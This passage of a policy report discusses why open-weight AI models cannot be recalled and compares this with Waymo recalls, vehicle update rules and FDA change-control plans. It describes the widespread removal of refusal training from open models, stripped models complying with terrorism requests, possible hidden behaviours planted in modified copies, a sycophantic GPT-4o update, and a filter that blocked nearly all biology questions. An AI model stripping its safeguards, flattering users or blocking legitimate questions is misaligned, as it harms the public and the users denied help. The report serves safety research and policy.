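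By then several people had downloaded the files and re-uploaded them to GitHub and Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*. OctoAI kept hosting its copy and noticed that the withdrawal had made people more curious about the model, because they assumed it must be toxic.

WizardLM-2 probably wasn't especially toxic, at least by the standards of the time. OctoAI had a testing company called Vijil try to provoke the model into producing toxic text such as insults, threats and profanity. WizardLM-2 passed an average of 98 percent across nine groups of tests, against 89 percent for the Mistral model it was built on. OctoAI was selling access to WizardLM-2, so it had an interest in a good result, and Vijil's test doesn't show that the model would have passed Microsoft's own check. But the result suggests that Microsoft was lucky. If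 the model had turned out to be dangerous, the company would have had no better way of getting the copies back.

In May 2025, about thirteen months after the team promised to release the model again, one of the team's senior researchers announced that he and his colleagues had left Microsoft for the Chinese company Tencent (Wiggers, 2025, *Tencent hires WizardLM team, a Microsoft AI group with an odd history*). In mid-2026, the surviving copy on Hugging Face still showed 9,808 downloads in a month.

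### Gemma leaves one website

In November 2025, Google withdrew Gemma, its family of open-weight models, from AI Studio, a Google website where developers try out models. Gemma had produced a false accusation against Senator Marsha Blackburn, with links to news articles that did not exist. According to TechRadar's *Google shutters developer-only Gemma AI model*, Google said that non-developers had been asking Gemma factual questions in AI Studio, and that it "never intended this".

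Google removed Gemma from AI Studio but left it available to developers through the API, according to Android Authority's *Google's AI just talked its way into maybe its biggest trouble yet* (2025). The removal did not affect copies that people had already downloaded. In a letter to Google's chief executive, Blackburn (2025) rejected the removal as a remedy and wrote that more than 200 million people had downloaded the model. The actual number of people is probably lower, because one person or automated system can download a model many times, but even a small fraction of 200 million would be too many copies to trace.

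Google's response made sense if the problem was that the wrong people were using Gemma, because AI Studio was the easiest place for them to find it. It made less sense as an answer to Blackburn, who objected to what the model produced. Google had told her that such errors are inherent to all language models. If so, Google had no corrected version to offer, and a recall would have meant giving up the model.

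### Why a recall fails

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two of OpenAI's releases. OpenAI could replace the flattering version of GPT-4o with the previous one, but it could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download from Hugging Face more than three million times a month.

Each downloaded copy works without the maker or the other copies, so deleting the original only stops new downloads from that address. A recall succeeds only if every holder cooperates, which is very unlikely even when nearly all of them are willing. If 500 people download a model before its maker withdraws it, and each independently has a 1 percent chance of putting a copy back online, the chance that nobody does is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7 percent. The withdrawal may also make a copy more likely to reappear,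 as it seems to have done with WizardLM-2.

Holders of a copy have no obligation to install a fix, and usually no automatic way to receive one. When Amazon repaired its programming assistant, customers' code editors fetched the clean version automatically, whereas weights saved on somebody's disk stay the same unless the holder replaces them.

If the developer publishes a corrected version, people who have the old one can keep using it. Some never hear about the correction. Others have built a product around the old model's behavior and don't want to test a new one. When the fault is a dangerous ability, the people most likely to misuse it also want to keep the old version.

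The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* agrees that nobody can roll back an open release, but argues that withdrawing one is still worthwhile. Stopping official downloads slows the spread, and a safer replacement can make the old model obsolete sooner. Offering a replacement should work fairly well with ordinary users, who tend to switch to the newest and best model. But the new model has to be more capable to attract them, and anyone who removes its safeguards also gets the extra capability.

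### Modified copies in 2026

Most large developers train their open models to refuse harmful requests, but other people remove that training and publish the result. The best count of these modified models is in 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), which covers January 2024 to early March 2026. It reports 3,471 original models on Hugging Face with their safeguards removed, and another 8,164 copies compressed or converted to run on ordinary computers.

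The people who remove safeguards and the people who repackage the results are mostly different. At least 1,055 accounts had published an original model with its safeguards removed, and 61 percent of those had published only one. Repackaging is much more concentrated, with three accounts responsible for 52 percent of the copies. After a new tool automated removal in late 2025, the number of new originals rose from about 89 a month to about 338.

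10a Labs also found 1,643 software projects on GitHub built on these models. It classed a quarter as explicitly malicious, meaning their makers had designed them for hacking, fraud or similar purposes. The rest could serve harmful or legitimate ends.

These figures are rough. An AI model did the sorting in one pass, and nobody checked a sample by hand. The researchers counted pages on Hugging Face, so the same weights can appear many times, and they left out other hubs and private copies. WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR story, reports over 6,000 models modified by one common method, up from about 600 in 2024. The two totals use different definitions of a modified model, so they can't be added or compared directly, but both show rapid growth.

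Reliable download figures are harder to find. Digital Today, repeating another outlet's report, says the maker of one removal tool claims that people have used it to produce more than 3,500 models with over 13 million downloads in total. He has a reason to report a high number. *The ATOM Report* (2026) counted over three billion downloads of about 1,500 prominent open language models between November 2023 and March 2026. If both figures are roughly right, the modified models had well under 1 percent as many downloads, though the periods and methods differ.

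A small share can still do harm. The article *Guardrails Under Test* describes a pilot study in which the organization Tech Against Terrorism asked 27 models for help with terrorism. Two were versions without safeguards, and they complied with 89 and 100 percent of the requests. The ordinary models were also a concern, since about a third of all the answers in the study gave real help beyond what a web search would have found. The article notes that removing safeguards can make a model less capable than the original.

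### The case for a copy of one's own

*Guardrails Under Test* is among the most worried works on the subject, but it states that it is "not an argument against open models". Organizations choose open models for privacy, cost and control, and a country that will never build a leading AI laboratory can run an open model on its own computers under its own laws.

The strongest argument for open weights is that they avoid the dangers of the update channel. The unapproved edit to Grok's prompt, the OpenAI update that made its model flatter users, and the sudden shutdown of Fable 5 all reached users because a company was running the model for them. When a model runs on the user's own machine, an insider, an intruder or a government that takes control of the maker can't change or shut down that copy, and a mistake by the maker can't spread to every user at once.

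Such a copy can also stay the same indefinitely. Its holder doesn't face withdrawals like those of three of the four models in Facchini's audit. A hospital that has spent a year checking an open model can keep using that exact model for as long as it has working hardware. The hospital also controls the serving software, the filters and the standing instructions, which an outside provider could change even when the customer has pinned a model name. It can keep all of these fixed, or change them and test each change before any patient is affected.

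Outsiders can examine open weights without asking permission. Casper and colleagues point out that the release of DeepSeek's R1 let independent researchers do safety work on a model close to the best then available. Gao and colleagues needed Meta's published weights to audit Llama hosts. With a closed model, researchers see only what the company allows, and they lose that access when the company retires the model.

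Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who makes a tool for removing safeguards, told NPR that a very small set of companies now decides what AI may say, and that keeping unrestricted models for the powerful "will lock in power structures forever". People who reject his tool can still take this concern seriously, because companies that can correct every copy of a model can also impose their opinions through every copy, as can anyone who gains control of those companies.

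Open-weight models probably bring economic benefits, but these are poorly measured. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites an estimate that ordinary open-source software will add about 2.2 percent to national economies in the long run, and notes that comparable studies of open AI models are scarce.

WizardLM-2 also partly supports the case for models that cannot be recalled. Its users kept a good model that did well on an outside test, even after Microsoft had deleted it and its developers had moved to another company. If Microsoft had been able to delete users' copies remotely, they would have lost the model because of a missed step in the release process.

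The benefits depend on running the model oneself. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, published in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many for a home computer. People who use a model like that through a hosting company must trust that company not to change it, although they can move to another host that has the same weights.

### What a holder is still exposed to

A user who goes without the developer's updates also misses its fixes and has to find faults without its help. The user still has to download the model from somewhere, and that download can contain a harmful change, just as an update can.

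After Microsoft's team deleted its models, *Mirrors of deleted WizardLM models* (ethanc8, 2024) listed places to find copies, but warned that ethanc8 had not verified that they were identical to the originals. The deletion left WizardLM-2 in circulation but removed the official copy that people could have checked the others against. A signature from Microsoft would have let downloaders confirm that a copy was genuine, no matter who had shared it. Without one, they had to trust a stranger's copy or find someone who had recorded the hashes before the deletion.

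Casper and colleagues warn that open models often pass through several rounds of modification by different people in different countries, and that any round could introduce a hidden harmful behavior. Repackaged copies are an obvious place to do this, because the original maker's signature no longer covers them. It is not known how often anyone has done so. The 10a Labs count covers only models whose publishers advertise that they have removed the safeguards, and someone planting a hidden behavior would be unlikely to advertise it.

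Users can also weaken a model's safety training by accident. Özcan and colleagues describe research in which this happened while people were adapting a model to a harmless task, and the usual tests often missed the change. A company that hosts its own model can therefore end up with one that is less safe than the version it downloaded, with no developer monitoring complaints.

Some of the people harmed by open-weight models never chose to use them and get no benefit from version pinning. According to Casper and colleagues, modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse.

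### Keeping dangerous knowledge out

A developer that can't correct a model after release has to do more beforehand. One approach is to remove dangerous material from the training text. A model trained to refuse questions about biological weapons may still contain the answers, and someone who removes the refusals can get at them. They would get much less from a model that never learned the subject.

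The 2025 study *Deep Ignorance*, by researchers at EleutherAI, the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, tested this by filtering text related to biological threats out of the training data. The institute reports that the filtering was more than ten times as effective at resisting harmful retraining as defenses added after training, without a significant loss in general performance. The filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing power needed to train the model, though it also removed many harmless documents.

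Casper and colleagues, several of whom worked on that study, acknowledge its limits. The filtered model could still answer questions about biological threats if someone gave it a textbook or paper containing the answer. An AI that can search the web may find such material itself, so keeping the knowledge out of the model protects less than it used to. The model resisted thousands of steps of retraining, but that much retraining may not cost an attacker very much. OpenAI's researchers also found that the version of filtering they tried in gpt-oss was ineffective. Success appears to depend on how a developer does the filtering, and developers publish too little about their filters for outsiders to work out why some work and others don't.

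Filtering seems to work for whole fields of technical knowledge, but it works poorly for general tendencies such as toxicity, which Microsoft forgot to test for. In computer security, attackers and defenders use the same knowledge, so removing it would make the model worse at both attack and defense. Microsoft's team couldn't have used filtering anyway, because the team started from a model that Mistral had already trained.

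### Testing the worst version first

Ordinary safety tests measure a model as its maker releases it. For an open model, it matters more what the model could do after a capable person has tried to make it dangerous. To test this before releasing gpt-oss in 2025, OpenAI trained versions of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and computer attacks, then compared them with other models. The modified gpt-oss still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" risk level. Compared with other open models, it seemed to add a little capability in biology and not much overall. OpenAI took these results as support for releasing gpt-oss.

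This is the right test because it measures the risks that will remain after release, when the model can't be recalled. The UK AI Security Institute ranks data filtering and audits of this kind, in which testers have full access to the model, as the two most important measures. But few developers run such audits. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open model whose developer had reported such tests before release.

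The test also depends on the testers' resources and ideas. OpenAI's team had money, skill and computing power, but it tried only the modifications it could think of in 2025. If someone later finds a more effective one, the maker of a closed model can add a filter or cut off access. The maker of an open model can't do that to copies people already have, so the test result has to remain true for as long as anyone keeps one. This argues for a wide safety margin, with a narrow pass counted as a fail.

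Comparing a model with other open models can also mislead. If each developer shows only that its model is a little more dangerous than what is already available, the small increases in danger can add up to a large one, and nobody can recall the models.

### Releasing in stages

A developer can also offer a model through its own service first and publish the weights later. Until it publishes them, it can still withdraw the model completely. A single day of hosted access would very probably have been enough for WizardLM-2, because the team noticed the missing test within hours and could have corrected the mistake with no copies in circulation.

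Moonshot AI began serving Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and published the weights on July 27. A joint evaluation by the British and American government testing bodies found that the served model was well behind the best closed models at attacking computer systems. It completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the strongest American systems completed 28.5. But its safeguards did nothing to stop it from attempting to develop attacks. Eleven days is long enough to discover such a problem but hardly long enough to fix it. A staged release helps only if the developer is prepared to postpone the next stage.

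While a model is available only through hosting, its developer can also observe how people use it with its safeguards in place, but someone planning to strip those safeguards has good reason to wait until the weights are released.

Researchers have looked for compromises in which users run some of the model themselves while the maker keeps control of an essential piece. The maker might keep a few layers of the model on its own server, or encrypt the weights. Casper and colleagues report that splitting a model slows it down, that attackers may be able to reconstruct a small missing portion, and that current encryption methods can handle only models with tens of millions of parameters, thousands of times smaller than the leading ones. With any of these methods, the maker could again switch the model off, so users would lose the main advantage of having it.

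### Hubs and hosts

Most people find open models on a few websites, which gives those sites some of the power that the maker has lost. 10a Labs calls repackaging the tightest bottleneck in the supply of modified models. One of the three largest accounts disappeared from Hugging Face after the researchers finished collecting data. It had 936 repackaged copies, 11 percent of all the copies they had found.

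10a Labs treats the disappearance as a sign that removal achieves little, because copies persist elsewhere. Its evidence is thin, since the researchers counted the copies once and did not publish a second count showing how many models became unavailable. It is just as reasonable to think that losing a tenth of the convenient copies at once made some difference, mainly to people without the skill to make their own. Convenience does seem to matter to application developers, since the number of new applications rose when a popular service made modified models easy to install, months before the surge in new models.

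Hubs would have to act with some care, because one of the other large accounts has published more than 26,000 models, of which only 364 appeared in the count. Closing it would mostly remove ordinary models. The repackaging is also concentrated only because a few people have chosen to do it for everyone, and others could take over. Weidmann told NPR that he was already working to keep his tool available if the hubs turned against it.

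Hubs also don't always enforce their own rules. Hugging Face forbids sexual images of people who have not consented to them. In the summer of 2026, AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* examined image-editing demonstrations hosted on the site and found evidence that only 3 percent checked what they produced. Those demonstrations run on the hub's own service, so they are much easier to stop than a file is to track down. A hub that leaves them running is unlikely to be thorough about downloads.

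Companies that run open models for customers can add filters, watch for abuse and stop serving a model, but they choose whether to do so. OctoAI kept WizardLM-2 after Microsoft withdrew it, and in 2026 OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to hosts, still had a page for the model, *WizardLM-2 8x22B*.

### Laws that order a recall

Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission may request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict it, or "withdraw or recall" it (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 93*). The Commission can back such a request with fines of up to 3 percent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). These powers took effect on August 2, 2026.

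A provider can withdraw an open model simply by taking down its official files. Article 93 does not specify what a recall would require for copies that other people have downloaded. The Act defines the recall of an AI system, as distinct from a model, as any measure "aiming to achieve" the system's return or to take it out of service or disable it. If the Commission read Article 93 the same way, a provider could comply by making a serious attempt, such as warning known users, asking hubs and hosts to remove their copies, and publishing a replacement. The model would still be available after the provider had complied.

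The power is still useful. A hospital, bank or cloud company has lawyers, insurers and a reputation to protect, so it is unlikely to keep running a model that the Commission has ordered off the market. The largest models also need expensive computers, which mostly belong to companies of this kind. A recall could therefore end most overt commercial use within weeks, though it would have little effect on a criminal with a copy on a private machine. That would achieve most of a recall's purpose when the fault harms people in ordinary use, such as bad medical advice, but not when the model helps someone build a weapon, because the few remaining copies would still be dangerous.

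Article 93 is addressed to providers, however, not to the hubs, hosts and businesses that would have to carry out most of a recall. Unless another law applied to them, they would be acting at the provider's request. *Guardrails Under Test* recommends legal duties that follow a model to the companies that run it, which would fill much of this gap. The Commission's AI Office would also need staff to pursue the copies. Christoph describes its unit for the riskiest models as small, and cites a recommendation that the office have at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

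California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers of the most expensive models to have the means for a "full shutdown" in place before training began. Early drafts alarmed supporters of open models, who feared that no developer could promise to shut down copies on other people's computers. The final bill limited this requirement to models and modified versions that the developer controlled.

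This was more realistic than ordering a recall that nobody can complete. Oddly, though, a developer that kept its model on its own servers would have had to maintain a way to shut it down everywhere, while one that published the weights would have escaped that duty for the copies it gave away, because it no longer controlled them. The bill partly made up for this by requiring developers to take reasonable care, before release, that neither the model nor modified versions of it would cause catastrophic harm. Özcan and colleagues note that the EU's Code of Practice similarly encourages developers of open models to concentrate on safeguards and documentation before release, because monitoring the models afterward is so difficult.

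## Driverless cars and medical devices: updates under safety law

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has the control over deployed copies of its software that a publisher of open weights gives up. It owns the cars it has had to recall, knows which software each one runs, and can change that software without asking a customer. When it finds a safety defect, it must still file a recall with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, even though no car has to go to a garage. Waymo describes the fault and the repair in a public report, and it has sometimes finished the repair before filing.

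### Waymo's recalls

The table shows four recalls from 2026, along with one from December 2025 that NHTSA reopened as a question eleven months later.

| Fault | Filed | Vehicles | Driving restricted | Software repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving on past stopped school buses | December 2025 | 3,067 | none reported | November 5–17, 2025 |
| Entering flooded roads | May 2026 | 3,791 | April 20 | still in development on May 6 |
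| Entering freeway construction zones | June 2026 | 3,871 | May 19 | June 16–29 |
| Misreading police directing traffic | November 2026 | 4,488 | none reported | finished November 6 |
| Entering closed freeway lanes | November 2026 | 4,488 | November 11 in California, then nationwide | none by November 30 |

An update caused the school bus fault. Waymo's cars already had features to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. The software could now treat a car stopped for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and make it drive on while the red lights were still flashing. The first known case was on September 22. On October 30 Waymo decided to send a repair outside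 its normal schedule, and it rolled the repair out in stages until November 17.

The repair may not have worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that NHTSA began examining 2,895 of the cars in November 2026 because most of the reported violations had happened after Waymo said the repair was complete. The school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 violations. In one, a car stopped briefly and then moved off while a student was crossing. Waymo says it has received no school bus citation since March 2026, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026). That is encouraging, but a violation leads to a citation only if somebody notices it. A count of every school bus the fleet has met since March would be much better evidence, and only Waymo is likely to have it.

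In April 2026, Waymo's cars drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix six times, and on May 18 seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes these errors to software that sometimes failed to recognize the construction zone and sometimes gave more weight to avoiding other hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving on May 19, started sending out new software four weeks later, and began returning to freeways on June 25.

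Waymo's cars were involved in eight more incidents in closed freeway lanes between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9, according to recall documents described in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). On November 6, Waymo had sent out an update meant to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the filing quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Motor1's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (2026) says three cars entered a closure on Route 101 on November 5, before the update. But on November 17, KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* placed this in the previous week, which fits the filing's date of November 9. The update had therefore probably been out for three days when it failed to prevent the same mistake.

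California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11, and Waymo then withdrew them from freeways everywhere else. Nobody had been hurt in the closed lanes. The cars still carry passengers on ordinary streets, and Waymo still tests on freeways with trained staff behind the wheel. The restriction will stay until Waymo shows the department that it has corrected the problem. Motor1 reports that Waymo must prove its cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, and that the department has set no timetable.

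Waymo finished the other November repair before it filed the recall. A car had followed a police officer's directions at an intersection, but then something blocked its view of the officer and a collision followed, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

### Restricting a fleet before repairing it

Waymo can restrict where and when its cars drive much faster than it can repair them. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car detected deep water on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and kept going. The same day, Waymo changed its maps and weather controls to keep cars off fast roads when flooding was likely. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) shows that Waymo was still working on a permanent repair more than two weeks later.

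A restriction is quick to introduce because the car only has to avoid the places where the difficult task comes up, rather than get better at the task. Freeways can be avoided using a map. Most passengers can still get where they are going by a slower route, so Waymo could leave the freeways for 37 days in the spring without closing its service. A hospital that had to switch off an AI system for that long might have nothing comparable to fall back on.

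Waymo sends these restrictions through its update channel too. An intruder or a careless employee who sent a false restriction might take every robotaxi in a city off the road at once. That would strand people, though it would be far less dangerous than a harmful change to the driving software.

### Rules for the channel itself

While a recall deals with a known fault, UN Regulation 156, which took effect in January 2021, covers how vehicle makers send updates. It applies in countries that have adopted it under a UN agreement on vehicle approval, including Japan and the members of the EU. The EU made it compulsory for new types of vehicle in July 2022 and for all new vehicles in July 2024. The United States is not a party to the agreement and lets makers certify their own vehicles, so the regulation doesn't govern Waymo's American fleet.

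A vehicle maker must first obtain a certificate for its software update management system, the set of procedures it follows for every update. The certificate is valid for up to three years. Before sending an update, the maker must identify which vehicles should receive it and confirm that the new software is compatible with each vehicle's existing configuration. It must also assess whether the update affects safety or anything the authorities checked when they approved the vehicle. If the update affects the approval, the maker must return to the authority before releasing it.

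The vehicle must accept only genuine, unaltered updates. Its approved systems carry a software identification number or an equivalent record of versions. An inspector can read this through a standard connection and compare it with the maker's records. Customers of most AI companies have only the model name that the company returns.

For wireless updates, the regulation also requires the vehicle to have enough power to finish the installation. If the installation fails, the vehicle must either restore the earlier version or enter a safe state, which may be less convenient because it could mean that the car won't start. CrowdStrike's customers would have had far less work if their computers had been able to restore the earlier file automatically. The maker must also tell the driver about the update beforehand and prevent driving during any installation that would make it unsafe.

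None of this guarantees that the new software drives well. Waymo's August 2025 release could have come from the right people, reached the right cars intact and been fully documented, and the cars would still have driven past school buses.

### Approving a change before the maker has made it

Medical regulators have tried to deal with the content of updates as well. In the United States, a maker that significantly changes an authorized medical device normally has to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again. This suits a hip implant better than an AI model that its maker wants to retrain every few months. In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit power to approve a predetermined change control plan, in which the maker asks for permission in advance. The FDA's final guidance for AI devices, published two years later, divides the plan into three parts:

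1. The description of modifications lists the specific changes the maker intends to make.
2. The modification protocol explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release it, and sets the score that each change must reach.
3. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, alone and in combination with the others, and explains how the testing controls the risks.

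If the FDA approves the plan along with the device, the maker can carry out the listed changes without another application. The maker can't release a retrained model under the plan if it misses its target score. Changes outside the plan are subject to the ordinary rules.

Caption Guidance, which the FDA authorized in February 2020, was an early example. It helps a nurse without ultrasound training take pictures of a patient's heart. It shows the nurse how to move the probe, estimates image quality and automatically records the image when it is good enough. The FDA's rule for this type of device requires the maker to define how large a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The maker must also state the risks of such changes and the measurements, passing scores and methods it will use to test them.

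Suppose the maker wants to retrain the software on more scans so that its quality estimates better match cardiologists' estimates. The description of modifications would specify that change and its limits. The plan could cover better estimates for the same heart images, but guiding scans of the liver would be a new medical use and need a new application.

In the protocol, the maker would state which patients' scans it will use, commit to keeping test scans separate from training scans, and set a passing score. In the original trial, eight nurses without ultrasound experience scanned 240 patients, and cardiologists judged the images good enough to assess the size and function of the heart's main pumping chamber for 237 patients (98.8 percent). The maker might require a retrained version to do about as well, including among patients who are hard to scan, such as those with obesity.

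The impact assessment would consider what happens if the new estimates are wrong. A doctor might miss fluid around the heart if the software rates a blurred image too highly, whereas the nurse loses a few minutes if it rates a clear image too low. The first error is much worse, so the protocol should test for it more strictly. The assessment must also cover combinations of changes. OpenAI might have benefited from that requirement in April 2025, when it combined several changes to GPT-4o that had each looked good alone.

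If a maker can retrain as often as it likes, a version that isn't good enough may eventually reach a fixed passing score by luck. Suppose each such version has a 5 percent chance of passing. If the maker tests 20 of them on independent sets of patients, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. The maker could then release that version in good faith. A careful plan would limit the number of attempts, or require any version that passes to pass again on new patients.

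By mid-2025 the FDA had listed more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices, but only a small minority had one of these plans approved. Many of the devices are older than the law, and a maker that rarely changes its software has little reason to write a plan.

### The European rules

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers most products with software, including apps, that connect to other devices or networks. It leaves out cars and medical devices, which have their own rules. Since September 11, 2026, makers have had to report any vulnerability that attackers are using, with a first warning within 24 hours. The main duties apply from December 11, 2027.

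Makers will then have to fix vulnerabilities without delay, distribute the fixes securely and normally provide them free of charge. Where it suits the product, security updates must install automatically by default, but users must be able to turn this off easily and to postpone an update for a time. This division of power is sensible because most people never change a default, so most products get repaired, while someone doing urgent work can postpone the update.

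The Act also requires makers to send security fixes separately from new features where this is technically possible. A customer could then accept a repair without accepting a redesigned product. An AI company can separate out a fix to its app, and often a fix to a safety filter. It can't easily isolate a fix to the model's weights, because further training tends to have side effects. The Act concerns security, so it would not have required OpenAI to repair a model that flattered people.

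The EU's AI Act sets broader duties for AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring and many medical devices. A provider that has reason to think its system breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, and must inform the businesses that use it. If the system endangers people's health, safety or rights, the provider must also tell the authorities. The provider must act without waiting for a request, unlike when the Commission uses its power to seek the recall of a general-purpose model.

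The AI Act has a version of the FDA's plan. A substantial modification to a high-risk system requires a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the law's requirements. But if a system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial. The Act gives much less detail than the FDA about what such a plan should contain.

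These rules were originally due to apply in August 2026 to listed uses such as hiring, and in August 2027 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The Commission proposed a postponement in November 2025. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed that the rules would apply to the listed uses from December 2, 2027, and to AI in regulated products from August 2, 2028. Driverless cars remain mostly under vehicle law.

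### Whether this would work for general-purpose AI

The FDA's approach depends on knowing what the product is for. Caption Guidance helps people take pictures of the heart, so its maker can list the changes it wants and measure whether the pictures get worse. People use a chatbot to write software, practice French and ask about chest pain, and nobody can set a passing score for every use. If OpenAI had written such a plan for GPT-4o in early 2025, the plan would probably have left out sycophancy, because OpenAI had no test for it. The sycophantic update could then have met every condition in the plan and gone out with a regulator's approval, which might have made OpenAI slower to withdraw it.

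Restrictions are also harder to define for chatbots. Waymo can exclude freeways by location, but whether a question involves dangerous biology can only be estimated from its wording. As a result, the first filter on Anthropic's Fable 5 blocked almost every biology question.

Outsiders also have a harder time checking whether a chatbot repair has worked, because chatbots give bad advice in private. Waymo's cars passed school buses in public, so Austin's schools could count the violations without the company's help. Waymo's June repair didn't last, even though its cars drive in public and staying out of closed lanes is a well-defined task, which is a bad sign for repairs to products with thousands of uses.

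But companies also change general-purpose AI without retraining the whole model. They edit system prompts, adjust filters and redirect requests, and they can describe many of these changes in advance. Anthropic could have written a plan for the Fable 5 filter before launch. The plan might have allowed staff to rewrite the filter's rules, required the new version to stop at least as many dangerous requests as the old one, and limited how many harmless questions it could divert. The limit would have helped nurses, and Anthropic could still have made the change in weeks.

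A plan also commits the company to a standard before it sees the results. In April 2025, OpenAI's managers had good usage figures and uneasy testers, and they had to decide what mattered after they knew which answer would let them launch. A written rule that serious doubts from expert testers would stop a release might have held them back, even without a score for flattery. Nobody can foresee every fault with or without a plan, so this is not a reason to launch without one.

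A customer can give a general model the narrow purpose it lacks. For example, a hospital that uses the model only to summarize discharge notes can run the kind of pre-adoption test that Chishti and colleagues describe, checking for errors that would harm a patient. Pinning a version doesn't keep out every change, and the disclosure triggers that Abraham and Bucknall propose would help the hospital deal with those that still get through.

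Regulation 156 is easier to apply to AI than the FDA's plans, because most of it doesn't require anyone to predict how a model will behave. An AI company can protect its updates against tampering, record which version each customer received and keep the previous one ready, whatever people use the model for. Advance approval seems reasonable for a filter or a model with one medical task. For a newly trained general-purpose model, a plan written months earlier would mostly contain the developer's guesses, so approving it would be a poor substitute for testing the model itself.
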